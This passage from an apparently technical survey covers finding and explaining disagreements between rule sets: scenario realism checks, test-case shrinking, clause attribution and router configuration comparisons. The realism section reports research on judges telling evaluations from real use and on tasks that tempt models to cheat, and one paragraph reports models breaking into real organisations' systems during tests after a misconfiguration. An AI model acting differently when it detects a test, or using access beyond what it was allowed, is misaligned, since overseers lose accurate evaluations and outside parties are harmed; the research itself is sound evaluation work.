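3. Convert the numbers back into paths and run the planner again, so that the car can react.
4. Repeat the adjustments. If they produce a collision, look for a path that would have let the car avoid it, and discard the scene if the search finds none.

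The researchers tested a simple rule-based planner on fewer than 500 scenes, which they had selected as likely to produce useful collisions. The planner crashed in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals. In 86.8% of the crashes, the search found a path that avoided the collision.

They also compared STRIVE with a method that adjusts one vehicle's acceleration directly, without the traffic model. In this test the car simply replayed its recorded path. The results cover only scenes where both methods caused a collision:

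| Measure | STRIVE | No traffic model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of the colliding vehicle | 0.98 m/s² | 2.00 m/s² |
| Colliding vehicle leaves the drivable area | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| Collision was avoidable | 83.5% | 73.4% |

STRIVE's vehicles drove more plausibly on these measures, though about one in nine still left the drivable area. The researchers also report that STRIVE's scenes are much more probable according to the traffic model, but STRIVE is designed to keep that probability high.

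The training data contains no collisions, so the network rates any path that leads to one as unlikely. When the penalty for unlikely paths was large, the search had difficulty producing collisions. Rempe and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty almost to zero for whichever vehicle is closest to colliding. That vehicle still has to move as a real one could, but the network no longer checks whether a driver would behave that way. Any plausibility score learned from ordinary use is likely to have this problem, because it is least reliable for the unusual cases the search is meant to find.

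Discarding unavoidable collisions makes sense for improving a planner, since the planner can't learn to avoid them, but it would be a mistake for comparing two sets of rules about what a car should do when it can't avoid a crash.

### Realism ratings for written scenarios

Researchers often ask people or another model to rate the realism of scenarios that a language model writes. These ratings can be hard to interpret. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), participants gave 100 scenarios an average of 4.10 out of 5 for "overall realism", but that score is the average of five ratings, including how clear the user's intention is and how important it is for an AI to handle the case well.

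Models and people agree only partly on how realistic a scenario is. The forum post *Do models know when they are being evaluated* reports an average correlation of 0.8 between models' and people's labels of scenarios as tests or real use, though the people often disagreed with one another. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares workers' ratings of risks from AI agents in their own jobs with a Gemini model's ratings. The workers gave the scenarios 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.00 for rarity, while the model gave 4.81 and 1.28. The workers rated 450 scenarios and the model rated all 8,356, so the different samples may account for part of the gap. A model trained on many accounts of similar incidents may also rate a situation as common even if it would be unusual in a particular workplace.

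The human ratings in *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI agents, are more informative because people rated each part of a scenario separately. They gave 3.88 for the plausibility of the agent's role and 3.83 for its environment, but only 2.93 for whether the tools suited the task and 2.70 for whether the task could be solved. Tools and solvability matter more to whether a situation could occur, because they depend on what the system can do and not on how believable the story is.

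A stricter test is to show people generated material next to real records. In *OSynth* (2026), people saw one excerpt from a real meeting and one from a synthetic meeting. Guessing would identify the synthetic excerpt 50% of the time. People identified it 56.3% of the time, compared with 79.6% when it came from a simpler generator.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) describes a similar test with a language model as the judge, using Petri, a tool in which one model simulates the user and the surroundings of the model under test. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the simulated transcript as the real one, so 50% would mean the judge does no better than chance. Giving Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% on coding tasks that tempt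 the model to cheat.

The judge also made mistakes about real transcripts. When Kissane and colleagues had it compare real conversations, it rated those with harmful requests as the least realistic. It sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. A filter based on this judge would therefore throw out situations that had happened, most likely those with harmful requests, where an overly permissive rule is most dangerous.

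The order of the transcripts matters too. In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon found that moving a simulated transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Claude Opus 4.5. When the same judges scored each transcript separately, no simulated transcript scored higher than any real one. The study used only ten transcripts of each kind, but the effect on Sonnet is large enough to take into account.

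Researchers have found ways to make these comparisons fairer. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes tests that continue real recorded sessions. Ten of the 30 real sessions used for comparison contain misbehaviour, so misbehaviour alone doesn't reveal that a session is a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares simulated and real transcripts of the same task, so an unusual task doesn't make the simulation look less realistic.

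However, a scenario can look real without being possible. In the earlier example, a user asks an email agent to send a furious resignation letter to the whole company. The request is believable, but the agent can't send the letter if the mail server stops agents from writing to company-wide lists. Listing the facts a scenario needs, such as the agent's tools and the user's permissions, and checking them against the system's settings and logs works better than asking for a realism score. The facts also have to be possible together.

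### When an excluded case matters

An assumption can be false from the start. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

An assumption can also fail when every component works correctly. In the file-deletion example, the sandbox controls where the agent writes, but the assumption is about where the agent's files are. If the user moves one of those files to the desktop, case 3 becomes possible.

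A situation's rarity in ordinary use offers little protection when someone is trying to cause it, and attackers may look for the inputs that a search excluded. One example is the student who receives one grade and assigns another in the same request. If the university's software accepts requests with several actions, the constraint that excluded this case has only hidden a way to cheat. Similarly, most of the problems that Brubaker and colleagues found needed invented certificates.

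The way people use a system can also change. Yang and colleagues mention a case from Google's Native Client where programmers reorganised some code and accidentally introduced an operation with undefined behaviour. The compiler then turned one of the sandbox's safety checks into an instruction that does nothing. Similarly, if a new version of the file-deletion agent can write to a shared folder, case 3 may come up every day.

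### Keeping the assumption with the case

Anyone who discards a divergence should keep a record of it, together with the assumption that excluded it and whatever is supposed to make that assumption true. For the file-deletion rules, the record might look like this:

| Discarded cases | Verdicts | Assumption | What makes it true | Raise an alert if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | only B permits | S implies P | The meaning of "approved" | S is true and P is false |
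| 3 | only B permits | C implies I | The sandbox, and nobody moving the files | C is true and I is false |

Even the logical assumption needs an alert, because software applies the rules to stored values. If separate programs record P and S, a fault in either can produce a record of case 2, and B will then permit a deletion that A forbids.

Some assumptions don't need monitoring. To find out which ones do, run the search again with one assumption reversed and the others unchanged. Reversing "C implies I" returns case 3, so the team should monitor it. Suppose the team had also assumed that users never approve the deletion of files the agent created. Reversing that assumption gives cases 7, 8, 15 and 16 if the sandbox assumption is dropped, and only 15 and 16 if it is kept. The rules agree in all four, so the assumption hides no disagreement. (Two assumptions can also fail together, so it is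 worth running one search without any of them.)

If an alert shows that an assumption has failed, the team should restore every case that the assumption excluded and repeat the comparison without it. Until the rules agree on those cases, the software can refuse the action or ask the user.

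## How is a scenario reduced to the smallest case that still separates the rules?

Even when a divergence has survived the checks on the judge, the vocabulary and the situation, it can be hard to see what causes it. Searches and language models tend to produce long scenarios, and most of the details usually have nothing to do with the disagreement. Suppose an agent wants to delete a file, and the scenario has eight details:

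1. It is Friday afternoon.
2. The file is in the working directory.
3. The file is a spreadsheet.
4. The disk is almost full.
5. The agent is preparing a sales report.
6. The file takes up 40 megabytes.
7. The user created the file last year.
8. The user is in a meeting.

The scenario mentions no approval, so we assume there was none. Rule A permits the deletion and rule B forbids it. This is case 9 from the first section with six irrelevant details added, but a reader might think the full disk or the absent user causes the divergence. Long scenarios also make it hard to notice that two divergences have the same cause. According to Trail of Bits' *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About Test-Case Reduction* (2019), engineers often can't tell whether a bug is a duplicate, or a bug at all, until they simplify the test case.

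Shrinking removes or simplifies parts of the scenario for as long as it still separates the rules. After each change, two things have to be true:

- The verdicts still differ in the same direction.
- The scenario is still valid, which means that it could occur and that it states every fact the rules need.

The direction of the disagreement matters because a few changes can reverse it. If the file moves outside the working directory and the agent becomes its creator, case 9, which only A permits, turns into case 3, which only B permits.

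### Delta debugging

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this process for inputs that crash programs. Their algorithm, ddmin, tries to remove large pieces before small ones. Applied to a scenario, it works like this:

1. Divide the details into n parts of roughly equal size, starting with n = 2.
2. Test each part alone. If one still separates the rules, discard everything else and return to step 1 with n = 2.
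3. Otherwise, leave out one part at a time and test the rest. If the rest still separates the rules, discard the missing part and continue with n − 1 parts, but never fewer than two.
4. Otherwise, double n and try again. If there are fewer than 2n details, make each detail its own part.
5. Stop when every part is a single detail and the algorithm can't leave out any of them.

In the eight-detail scenario, only details 2 and 7 matter. Without the location A has no verdict, and without the file's origin B has none. The algorithm finds the pair in 16 tests, if it doesn't repeat a test it has already run:

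| Tests | Details included | Still separates the rules? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1234; 5678 | no | use four parts |
| 3–6 | 12; 34; 56; 78 | no | leave out one part at a time |
| 7 | 345678 | no | leave out the next part |
| 8 | 125678 | yes | discard 3 and 4 |
| 9 | 1278 | yes | discard 5 and 6 |
| 10–13 | 1; 2; 7; 8 | no | leave out one detail at a time |
| 14 | 278 | yes | discard 1 |
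| 15 | 28 | no | leave out the next detail |
| 16 | 27 | yes | discard 8 and stop |

For a scenario this short, removing the details one by one would take fewer tests than ddmin, eight to reduce the scenario and two to confirm the result. ddmin has the advantage on long inputs. In one of Zeller and Hildebrandt's case studies, the Mozilla browser crashed when it printed a web page of 896 lines. The algorithm needed 57 tests to find a single line that caused the crash. It also reduced the 95 user actions in the bug report to three: opening the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it.

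The final scenario is 1-minimal, which means removing any single remaining detail ends the divergence. This holds because ddmin stops only after it has tried removing each one separately.

For a scenario with k details, the algorithm needs k² + 3k tests in the worst case, or 88 for eight details. In that case, every test is inconclusive until the parts are single details, which takes 4k tests. The algorithm can then remove only the last detail it tries in each round, which takes another k² − k tests. In the best case, one detail causes the divergence by itself and every scenario containing it diverges, so the algorithm needs at most 2 log₂ k tests, or six for eight details. A language-model judge gives two verdicts per test, so at one second per verdict, the worst case for 100 details would take nearly six hours.

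### Why the result may not be the smallest

A 1-minimal scenario can still contain details that the algorithm could remove together. Suppose a scenario has these four, in this order:

1. The file is in the working directory.
2. The user approves the deletion.
3. The user created the file last year.
4. The user withdraws the approval.

Only A permits the deletion. Without the withdrawal, both rules permit it. Without the approval, there is nothing to withdraw, so the scenario is invalid. Without the location or the origin, one of the rules has no verdict. No single detail can be removed, so ddmin stops with all four. But the approval and its withdrawal could be removed together, leaving the earlier two-detail scenario. If the location and the origin had been listed first, ddmin would have found that smaller scenario in its first test.

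To be certain of finding the smallest case, a program may have to test every subset of the details, and 30 details have more than a billion subsets. A faster improvement is to finish by trying to remove each pair of details, which takes only six tests for four details but would still miss a group of three that can only be removed together. MacIver (2018), in *A pathological example for test-case reduction*, argues that no such fix solves the general problem, because he can always construct another example where it fails.

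The result can also depend on chance. MacIver (2020), who created the Python testing library Hypothesis, discusses another writer's example of a test that takes three whole numbers as input. When that writer ran it through Hypothesis, different runs ended at (5, 6, 5), (0, 4, 0) and (−114, −114, −26354). The second is probably the simplest by the library's standard, but Hypothesis can't reliably reach it from the others. It is therefore worth shuffling the details, shrinking the scenario several times and keeping the shortest result.

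### Keeping the scenario valid

Zeller and Hildebrandt's algorithm uses no information about what the parts mean. When it shortened a C program one character at a time, most of the late attempts weren't valid C, and it took over 700 tests to get from 755 characters to 77. Shrinking a scenario causes similar problems. For example, if an approval in this session sets both S and P, deleting only P produces an impossible case.

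QuickCheck, an older testing library for Haskell, simplifies the generated value itself, using a shrinking function for its type of data that has to preserve any rules the value must obey. Hypothesis, another testing library, instead records the random choices that the generator made, simplifies those choices and runs the generator again (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020, *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*). If the generator for the file-deletion rules sets P to true whenever S is true, every simplified case will obey that assumption too.

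C-Reduce uses knowledge of C and C++ to shrink programs in passes, each of which tries one kind of simplification. A similar tool for agents' scenarios might first remove whole conversations, then shorten file paths, then merge sessions. Regehr writes on his blog that the order of C-Reduce's passes often has little or no effect on the final result. He leaves open whether a tool without knowledge of the language could do as well.

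### Minimal solutions from a solver

A solver can search for small cases from the start. *Aluminum* (Nelson, Saghafi and colleagues, 2013) modifies Alloy, a tool that finds scenarios satisfying a logical specification, so that it shows only minimal ones. A scenario is minimal if no smaller subset of its facts also satisfies the specification. The user can then add facts, and the tool shows which additions are consistent with the specification.

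For the file-deletion rules, the solutions to "A and not B" are cases 5, 9 and 13. Only P is true in case 5, only I is true in case 9, and both are true in case 13. Case 13 includes the facts of the other two, so only cases 5 and 9 are minimal. They show the two separate reasons A is more permissive, which are an old approval and the file's location. Adding the missing fact to either one gives case 13, where the rules still disagree, but adding C or S would end the disagreement.

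This has an advantage over ddmin, which returns only one case at a time. Given case 13, ddmin would drop either the approval or the location, depending on their order, so anyone reading the result would see only half of the problem.

### Slippage

Slippage happens when the shrunken case separates the rules for a different reason than the original did. Suppose a search finds case 5, in which the file is outside the working directory, the agent didn't create it, and the user approved its deletion last week. A permits the deletion because of the old approval.

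Many shrinking tools also replace values with simpler ones. Such a tool might replace a long file path with a short one, which happens to move the file into the working directory. Next, it might remove the approval:

| Step | Case | File inside the directory? | Old approval? | Clause of A that permits the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | no | yes | approval |
| Shorter path | 13 | yes | yes | both |
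| Approval removed | 9 | yes | no | directory |

B forbids the deletion in all three situations, so both steps keep the same direction of disagreement. All three situations are also possible. But the last case doesn't involve last week's approval. If a programmer responds to it by deleting the directory clause from A, the rules will agree on case 9 but still disagree on case 5.

When Zeller and Hildebrandt tested Unix programs with random characters, they at first counted any crash as a success. For nroff, a text formatter, they reduced an input of 1,000 characters to two, but those two caused a different crash from the original. When they also required the same backtrace, a record of where the program was when it crashed, 60 characters remained.

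The equivalent for constraints is to record which clause decided each verdict in the original case and reject any change that makes a different clause decide. The next section covers how to identify those clauses. In the example, requiring the approval clause to keep permitting the deletion would allow the shorter path but block the removal of the approval. Requiring it to be the only clause that permits the deletion would block both changes. This stricter test is better here because case 13 mixes two causes.

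A stricter criterion makes shrinking slower and its results longer. The same nroff input took 55 tests under the loose criterion and 3,547 under the strict one. Zeller and Hildebrandt point out that a complete comparison of the program's behaviour would make almost all of the original input necessary. For the same reason, requiring a judge to give exactly the same explanation at every step would be a mistake. The deciding clauses should stay the same, but the wording can change.

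A case that the stricter test rejects may still be valuable. Case 9, for example, is a real disagreement, so the program should save it as a separate finding.

### Shortening a scenario written in prose

A scenario in ordinary language doesn't come as a list of independent details. Take the two email rules from earlier, one against sending messages the user hasn't read and one against sending messages that could embarrass the user. A language model might write this scenario, which only the first rule permits:

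"On Thursday evening, after his manager turns down a holiday request, Tom writes a furious resignation letter, reads it through twice and asks the agent to send it to the whole company."

Removing the day and the manager changes neither verdict. But if a program deletes "reads it through twice", the judge has to assume that Tom has read what he wrote. The assumption is reasonable, but a different judge might not make it, so the phrase should stay.

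Replacing a detail is often more informative than deleting it. If "a furious resignation letter" becomes "a furious message", it could still embarrass Tom, so the resignation isn't essential. With "furious" deleted, the judge might still imagine an angry letter. Replacing it with "polite" settles the tone, though a polite resignation sent to the whole company could still embarrass him. If Tom instead sends a polite message about a meeting room, the embarrassment is gone and both rules permit it.

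A replacement has to be neutral under both rules. Replacing "the whole company" with "a customer" keeps the sentence natural, but it could trigger a clause about external messages.

Programs can also shrink text word by word. The software manual *ddmin* shows the algorithm reducing "the quick brown fox" to "fox", the only word the test looks for. With a language-model judge, this could end in a fragment such as "furious letter company", which the model might still confidently call "forbidden". That answer wouldn't be evidence about the rules, because the fragment doesn't describe an action. Zeller and Hildebrandt's test has a third outcome, "unresolved", for inputs that neither pass nor fail. The judge should likewise be able to answer "can't tell", and the program should reject any change that leads to that answer.

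It is safer to shorten prose in stages, removing whole events first, then sentences, then phrases. Zeller and Hildebrandt shortened the web page in a similar way, first by lines and then by characters. Another option is to write the scenario as a list of facts, shrink the list, and have a language model turn each version into prose. Someone then has to check that the model hasn't added any facts.

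### Shrinking with an inconsistent judge

ddmin assumes that the same scenario always gets the same result, and a language-model judge may change its mind. If the judge misses a divergence, the algorithm keeps a detail it could have dropped, and the result is longer than necessary. A false divergence does more damage, because the algorithm then discards a detail that matters and never tries to restore it.

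In the eight-detail example, 12 of the 16 tests should find no divergence. If each of them has an independent 5% chance of reporting one falsely, the chance of at least one such error is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

If the program discards details only after a second positive result, as in the earlier section on judges, this chance falls to about 3%, assuming the errors are independent. Only the tests that report a divergence need repeating, which should be four of the 16. If a repeat misses a real divergence, the program keeps some irrelevant details, which it can try to remove again later.

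The software described in *ddmin* stores each result so that it never tests the same combination of details twice. This saves time when the test is consistent, but if the judge is inconsistent, a chance error becomes permanent. A program that uses an inconsistent judge should store every verdict on a scenario and collect more when the verdicts are almost evenly split.

Shrinking may even favour errors that the judge makes every time, because the algorithm tries many versions of a scenario and keeps those where the rules appear to diverge. The final case therefore needs fresh verdicts, ideally from the full protocol of repeated judgments and paraphrases described earlier. If it fails, the program can go back through the intermediate versions until one passes.

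### Pairs that differ in one fact

A small case can suggest too narrow a cause. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues asked students to correct a specification for a program that frees unused memory. The program failed when objects in memory referred to one another in a loop, and the students had to write a rule banning all such loops. One group saw only minimal counterexamples, which drew attention to objects that referred to themselves. Of its 35 students, 28 gave up and went back to the tool's ordinary output. Three of the remaining seven banned all loops, and three banned only self-references.

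The other group saw only the largest counterexamples and did no better. Ten of its 25 students gave up, and only two of the remaining 15 found the right rule. The study had too few students and too many dropouts to show which kind of example is better, but it does show that a minimal case isn't automatically a clear explanation.

One remedy is to show the case next to others that differ from it in one fact. For case 9, where only A permits the deletion, the comparisons are:

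| Change to case 9 | New case | Rule A | Rule B | Does the change end the disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file is outside the working directory | 1 | forbids | forbids | yes |
| The agent created the file | 11 | permits | permits | yes |
| The user approved the deletion last week | 13 | permits | forbids | no |
| The user approved the deletion in this session | 14 | permits | permits | yes |

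(The last change sets both P and S to true.)

Each pair shows whether the fact affects the disagreement and, if so, which rule depends on it. The file's location changes only A's verdict, and its creator changes only B's. *Applying Cognitive Principles* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports studies of people using a tool like Alloy, which found that examples that break the specification helped in some settings. Those results don't concern AI rules, but they give some support for showing a case where the disagreement disappears.

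Changing one fact at a time can also reveal that a case has more than one cause. Nelson, Danas and colleagues (2017), in *The Power of “Why” and “Why Not”*, call a fact locally necessary if changing it alone makes the specification false. For the specification "A and not B", the file's location is locally necessary in case 9. In case 13, neither the location nor the old approval is locally necessary, because either one alone is enough for A to permit the deletion. Someone who tested only single changes might conclude that neither matters, but changing both leads to case 1, where both rules forbid the deletion.

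For long scenarios, a second algorithm by Zeller and Hildebrandt can find such a pair automatically. It starts with one input that fails and one that doesn't, then shrinks the first and adds to the second until they differ as little as possible. On the C program that took over 700 tests to shorten, it found a two-character difference in 59 tests. However, both versions were still long, and a reader had to understand what they shared. With a scenario, it therefore makes sense to shrink first and then vary the few facts that remain.

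## How are divergences grouped and traced to the clauses that cause them?

A search can return thousands of divergences that have only a few causes. Brubaker and colleagues traced the disagreements from their 62,022 test certificates to 15 problems. Reading that many cases one by one is tedious, so after shrinking each case, it makes sense to find the clauses responsible and group cases that share a cause.

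### Which clauses produced the verdicts?

Attribution means finding the clauses responsible for a divergence. Each time a specification gives a verdict, the program records which clauses applied. It then removes or changes one of those clauses, repeats the comparison and checks whether the divergence disappears.

In the file-deletion example, rule A has a directory clause and a clause that accepts any approval. Rule B has a creator clause and one that accepts only approvals from this session. The table shows how three changes affect the four possible cases where the rules diverge:

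| Case | Clauses that applied | Remove A's directory clause | Remove A's approval clause | Let B accept any approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B: creator | remains | remains | remains |
| 5 | A: approval | remains | disappears | disappears |
| 9 | A: directory | disappears | remains | remains |
| 13 | A: directory and approval | remains | remains | disappears |
| New divergences | | case 11 | cases 6, 7 and 8 | none |

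In case 13, removing either of A's clauses alone doesn't end the divergence, but removing both does. The two clauses form a minimal correction set, which is a set of constraints whose removal fixes a problem, though removing only some of them doesn't. *Localizing Router Configuration Errors Using Minimal Correction Sets* (Gember-Jacobson, Shrestha and Sun, 2022) uses a solver to list such sets and so find the parts of a network's configuration that violate a requirement.

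If a rule forbids a deletion because none of its clauses applies, the test has no clause to remove, so it has to add a clause or widen an existing one, as in the table's last column.

A change that ends a divergence may not be a good repair. Removing A's directory clause ends the divergence in case 9 but creates one in case 11, where the agent wants to delete its own file in the working directory, so the total stays at four. Letting B accept any approval ends two divergences and creates none, but B's author may have excluded old approvals on purpose.

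A language-model judge can name the clause it relied on, but that explanation may be wrong. A better test is to delete the clause and ask the judge again, several times if its answers vary.

Attribution is harder in large programs. In *Taming Compiler Fuzzers*, Chen, Groce and colleagues (2013) needed to know which bug caused each of several thousand failures in a C compiler and a JavaScript engine. They planned to build a version of the software for each bug, with only that bug fixed, and run every failing test on all the versions to see which fix changed the result. This only partly worked because some fixes changed tens of thousands of lines. For the rest, the researchers sorted the tests by the revision that fixed them and inspected each one by hand. Removing a clause from a short list of rules is much easier, though clauses that refer to one another can cause the same problem.

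### Grouping by pairs of clauses

Once the program has recorded the clauses, it can group divergences by the pair of clauses, one from A and one from B, that decided the verdicts. *Campion* (Tang, Kakarla et al., 2021) does this for network routers. Companies often keep two routers from different manufacturers as backups for each other. These routers should behave identically, but their configurations are written in different languages.

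The tool, also called Campion, doesn't need to find individual divergences first. For filters that accept or reject messages, it works in three steps:

1. Divide each filter's possible inputs into classes, according to the path they take through its clauses.
2. Compare every class from one filter with every class from the other.
3. If two classes overlap and the filters treat them differently, report the overlap, the two actions and the lines responsible for each.

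One example comes from a university's Cisco and Juniper routers. Routers announce to each other which blocks of internet addresses they can reach, and both filters were supposed to reject announcements that involved certain blocks or carried certain tags. Each filter has three clauses, which makes nine pairs. Two of the pairs overlap and disagree:

| Announcements | Cisco | Juniper | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
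| Smaller blocks inside a listed block | rejects (clause 1) | accepts (clause 3) | Juniper's list matches only the whole block |
| Other blocks with only one of the two listed tags | rejects (clause 2) | accepts (clause 3) | Juniper's list requires both tags |

An existing solver-based tool returned one announcement that the routers treated differently, but did not identify the configuration lines responsible. Tang and colleagues got more examples from it by excluding those it had already found. The tool needed seven examples to cover the address ranges involved in the first difference. When they changed a single number in the Cisco configuration, it took 27 examples to find that difference at all.

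At a large cloud provider, operators used Campion to check more than 30 planned router replacements. It found four errors, one of which would have caused a severe outage. Each configuration had hundreds of lines or more, and Campion narrowed each difference to fewer than five lines. A plain text comparison would be less useful even if both configurations were written in the same language. According to Batfish's *Uncovering Configuration and Behavior Drift*, such comparisons report changes in whitespace and timestamps but don't show how a change affects the network.

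A pair of clauses doesn't always correspond to one cause. In the university's filters, a single missing entry in a list produced two of Campion's ten reported differences. Conversely, if a clause contains two mistakes, all the resulting divergences may end up in one group.

### Reading the most different cases first

Sometimes nobody can record the clauses, such as when one specification is a program whose code isn't available. The alternative is to compare the divergences and assume that similar ones probably have the same cause.

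Chen and colleagues use similarity to rank failing tests for people to read. Their method, furthest point first, starts a list with any test, then repeatedly adds the test whose nearest neighbour on the list is farthest away.

For the file-deletion rules, the distance between two cases could be the number of facts that differ. Suppose the list starts with case 9. Cases 3 and 5 are each two facts away from it, and case 13 is one fact away. If case 3 comes next, case 5 is still two facts from its nearest neighbour on the list, so it comes third. Case 13, which combines the causes of cases 5 and 9, comes fourth. A thousand copies of case 9 would come after that, because their distance from case 9 is zero.

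The researchers tested the method on three collections of failures, after shrinking the tests and removing duplicates:

| Failures | Tests | Bugs | Speed-up in finding every bug, compared with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler crashes | 704 | 11 | 32 times |
| C compiler produces wrong code | 1,275 | 35 | 2.6 times |
| JavaScript engine failures | 1,749 | 28 | 4.6 times |

For the JavaScript engine, the first 15 tests on the list exposed 11 bugs, compared with about five in random order. These results come from the best of many distance measures, so choosing one in advance may give worse results. For crashes, the best measure compared the text of the tests and the error messages. Bugs that make the compiler generate wrong code produce no error message, and for these the best measure compared which of the compiler's functions had run. Divergences between constraints usually produce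 no error message either, so a record of the clauses that applied is probably a good basis for the distance.

Clustering the tests and reading one from each cluster worked less well. For the wrong-code bugs, even the best clustering missed at least 15 of the 35. Chen and colleagues suspect that clustering handles outliers badly, and many bugs appeared in only one test. The blog post *Fuzzers Need Taming* says that outliers are likely to be interesting when a few bugs cause most of the failures. For constraints, an outlier might be the only divergence that involves a leaked password.

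Shrinking the tests was essential to the ranking. With the original JavaScript tests, which averaged over 100 kilobytes, the ranking was barely better than random order. But 23% of those tests triggered a different bug after shrinking, so slippage can be common.

The method can also push known problems down the list. If the list starts with examples of known bugs, tests similar to them come late. A reviewer comparing last year's rules with a revision could start the list with examples of the intended changes.

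### Describing a group with a pattern

A few examples may not show how far a group extends. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, describe PolicySummarizer, a tool that describes all the requests that one cloud policy allows and another doesn't:

1. It builds a finite automaton that accepts exactly those requests.
2. It converts the automaton into a regular expression, a pattern that matches text, for the names of the files or other resources involved.
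3. A language model simplifies the pattern.
4. The tool counts how many names match both patterns and divides by the number that match at least one. If this similarity is below a threshold set by the user, it returns the original pattern.

In one example, a musician edits a policy to publish some songs and their lyrics. The exact pattern has over 4,000 characters. The simplified one is equivalent and fits on a line:

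`(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`

The researchers also compared original policies with altered copies. The average similarity was 0.967 for requests that only the original allowed, and 0.894 for requests that only the copy allowed. Most of the simplified patterns were exact, but 25 of the 340 in the second group had a similarity of zero, so the check in step 4 is necessary. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change from 39% to 93%.

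The pattern covers only the names of resources, so it doesn't show who gained access or what they may do. A high similarity score can also hide a serious omission. If a pattern matches millions of harmless files correctly but leaves out one file of passwords, its score will still be almost perfect.

### A case study of deny rules

*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, preprint, October 2026) uses attribution to explain why rules written from a policy's text often contradict the policy. In the systems it covers, a machine-learning model decides who gets access, while a small trusted program refuses every request on a deny list. Someone usually writes that list from a description of the policy in ordinary language.

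The researchers used five public policies that each come with a description and formal rules. One researcher and three language models each wrote deny clauses from the descriptions, and the models never saw the formal rules. A program then checked every clause against every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy. A clause is wrong if it denies at least one request that the policy grants.

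Some clauses were wrong because the writer had misread a permission. "The author of an item can read it" doesn't mean that nobody else can. The researchers therefore counted separately the clauses based on sentences that state a restriction, such as "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices". The last two columns show what share of the requests granted by each policy the writer's whole list would have refused:

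| Writer | Wrong clauses from stated restrictions | Refused: E-Document policy | Refused: Workforce policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 16 of 23 | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 16% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 27% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 70% | 78% |

Across all the models, the clauses were wrong in 63 of 109 cases. The usual mistake was to apply an "only" from one rule to the whole policy. For example, the sentence about the sales department is rule 7 of the E-Document policy, but rule 12 lets auditors read invoices too. The policy grants a request if any rule allows it, so the "only" in rule 7 doesn't cancel rule 12. But a deny clause overrides every rule, so a deny clause based on rule 7 stops auditors from reading invoices.

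To test this explanation, the researchers recorded which rules granted each wrongly denied request. Of 137,454 such counterexamples, 97% were granted by rules other than the one the clause came from. This figure is less informative than it looks. A faithful version of "only the sales department" denies people outside that department, and rule 7 grants them nothing, so any counterexample must come from another rule. It is more informative that 86% of the counterexamples were granted only by rules in other subsections of the policy. (The two policies that state restrictions grant fewer than 50,000 requests between them, so the total counts many requests more than once.)

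Attribution also showed that limiting each clause to the organisation named in its section would fix only 11 of the 79 wrong clauses. Both policies cover several organisations, but most of the conflicts are between subsections, and the data has no field for those. Clauses for auditors and sales staff at the same bank, for example, would still conflict. Naming the organisation does help when the conflicting rules belong to different companies. In the Workforce policy, rule 15 lets only the Provisioning group at one company receive notices about refilling stock, while rule 19 lets only Technician Support receive them at another. The researcher's clause for rule 15 ignored the company and wrongly denied 20 requests. All three models included the company, and their clauses were correct.

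The check also passes any clause that covers no requests, because such a clause can't deny a request that the policy grants. Twelve of the models' 113 clauses passed for this reason. For example, one sentence restricts "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data are unregistered. Counting the requests that each clause covers identifies these clauses.

The sample is small. Only two of the five policies state any restrictions, the three models are from one company, and the researcher who wrote clauses had also seen the results of the checks. The error rates may differ for other policies or for professional administrators. But for 15 of the restrictions, everyone who tried to formalise them wrote a wrong clause, which suggests that the sentences were misleading and the writers weren't just careless.

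### Deciding which specification is wrong

The audit treats the formal rules as correct, so it always attributes the divergence to the deny clause. When neither specification is assumed correct, attribution shows where the two conflict but not which one to change. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) notes that finding an error requires a separate statement of the security goals. That statement could be a formal requirement, a set of test cases or a pattern in past decisions.

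Triage means deciding what to do about each group of divergences. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|
| A is wrong | A requirement, contract or decision by the rules' owner, independent of both texts, supports B's verdict |
| B is wrong | The same kind of evidence supports A's verdict |
| Both are defensible readings of an unclear intention | The owners have seen the case and still disagree or don't know, and no earlier document answers the question |
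| The difference is deliberate | A record from before the search explains it, or the owner can give a purpose that accounts for the whole group |

The university's replies about its routers include several of these outcomes. The operators called the difference in tags "an obvious mistake on our part" and said they had followed the wrong Juniper document. For the difference in address blocks, they agreed that something was wrong but weren't sure which router was right. More testing can't determine which one is right, so somebody has to decide what the network should do.

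Two routes existed on only one router as a deliberate workaround for another problem, but the operator still wanted to find a different solution. This case shows a weakness in a simpler test that Shen describes, which counts a suspicious setting as an error if the administrator is willing to fix it. Administrators may want to change a setting they chose on purpose, or leave a real error alone because fixing it is too much work.

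The Cisco router didn't pass tags on to some of its neighbours and the Juniper router did, but this difference had no effect because neither router attached any tags. Since the system's design excludes tags, the difference belongs on the list of discarded cases, along with the assumption that the routers don't add them. It would matter as soon as somebody configured them to do so.

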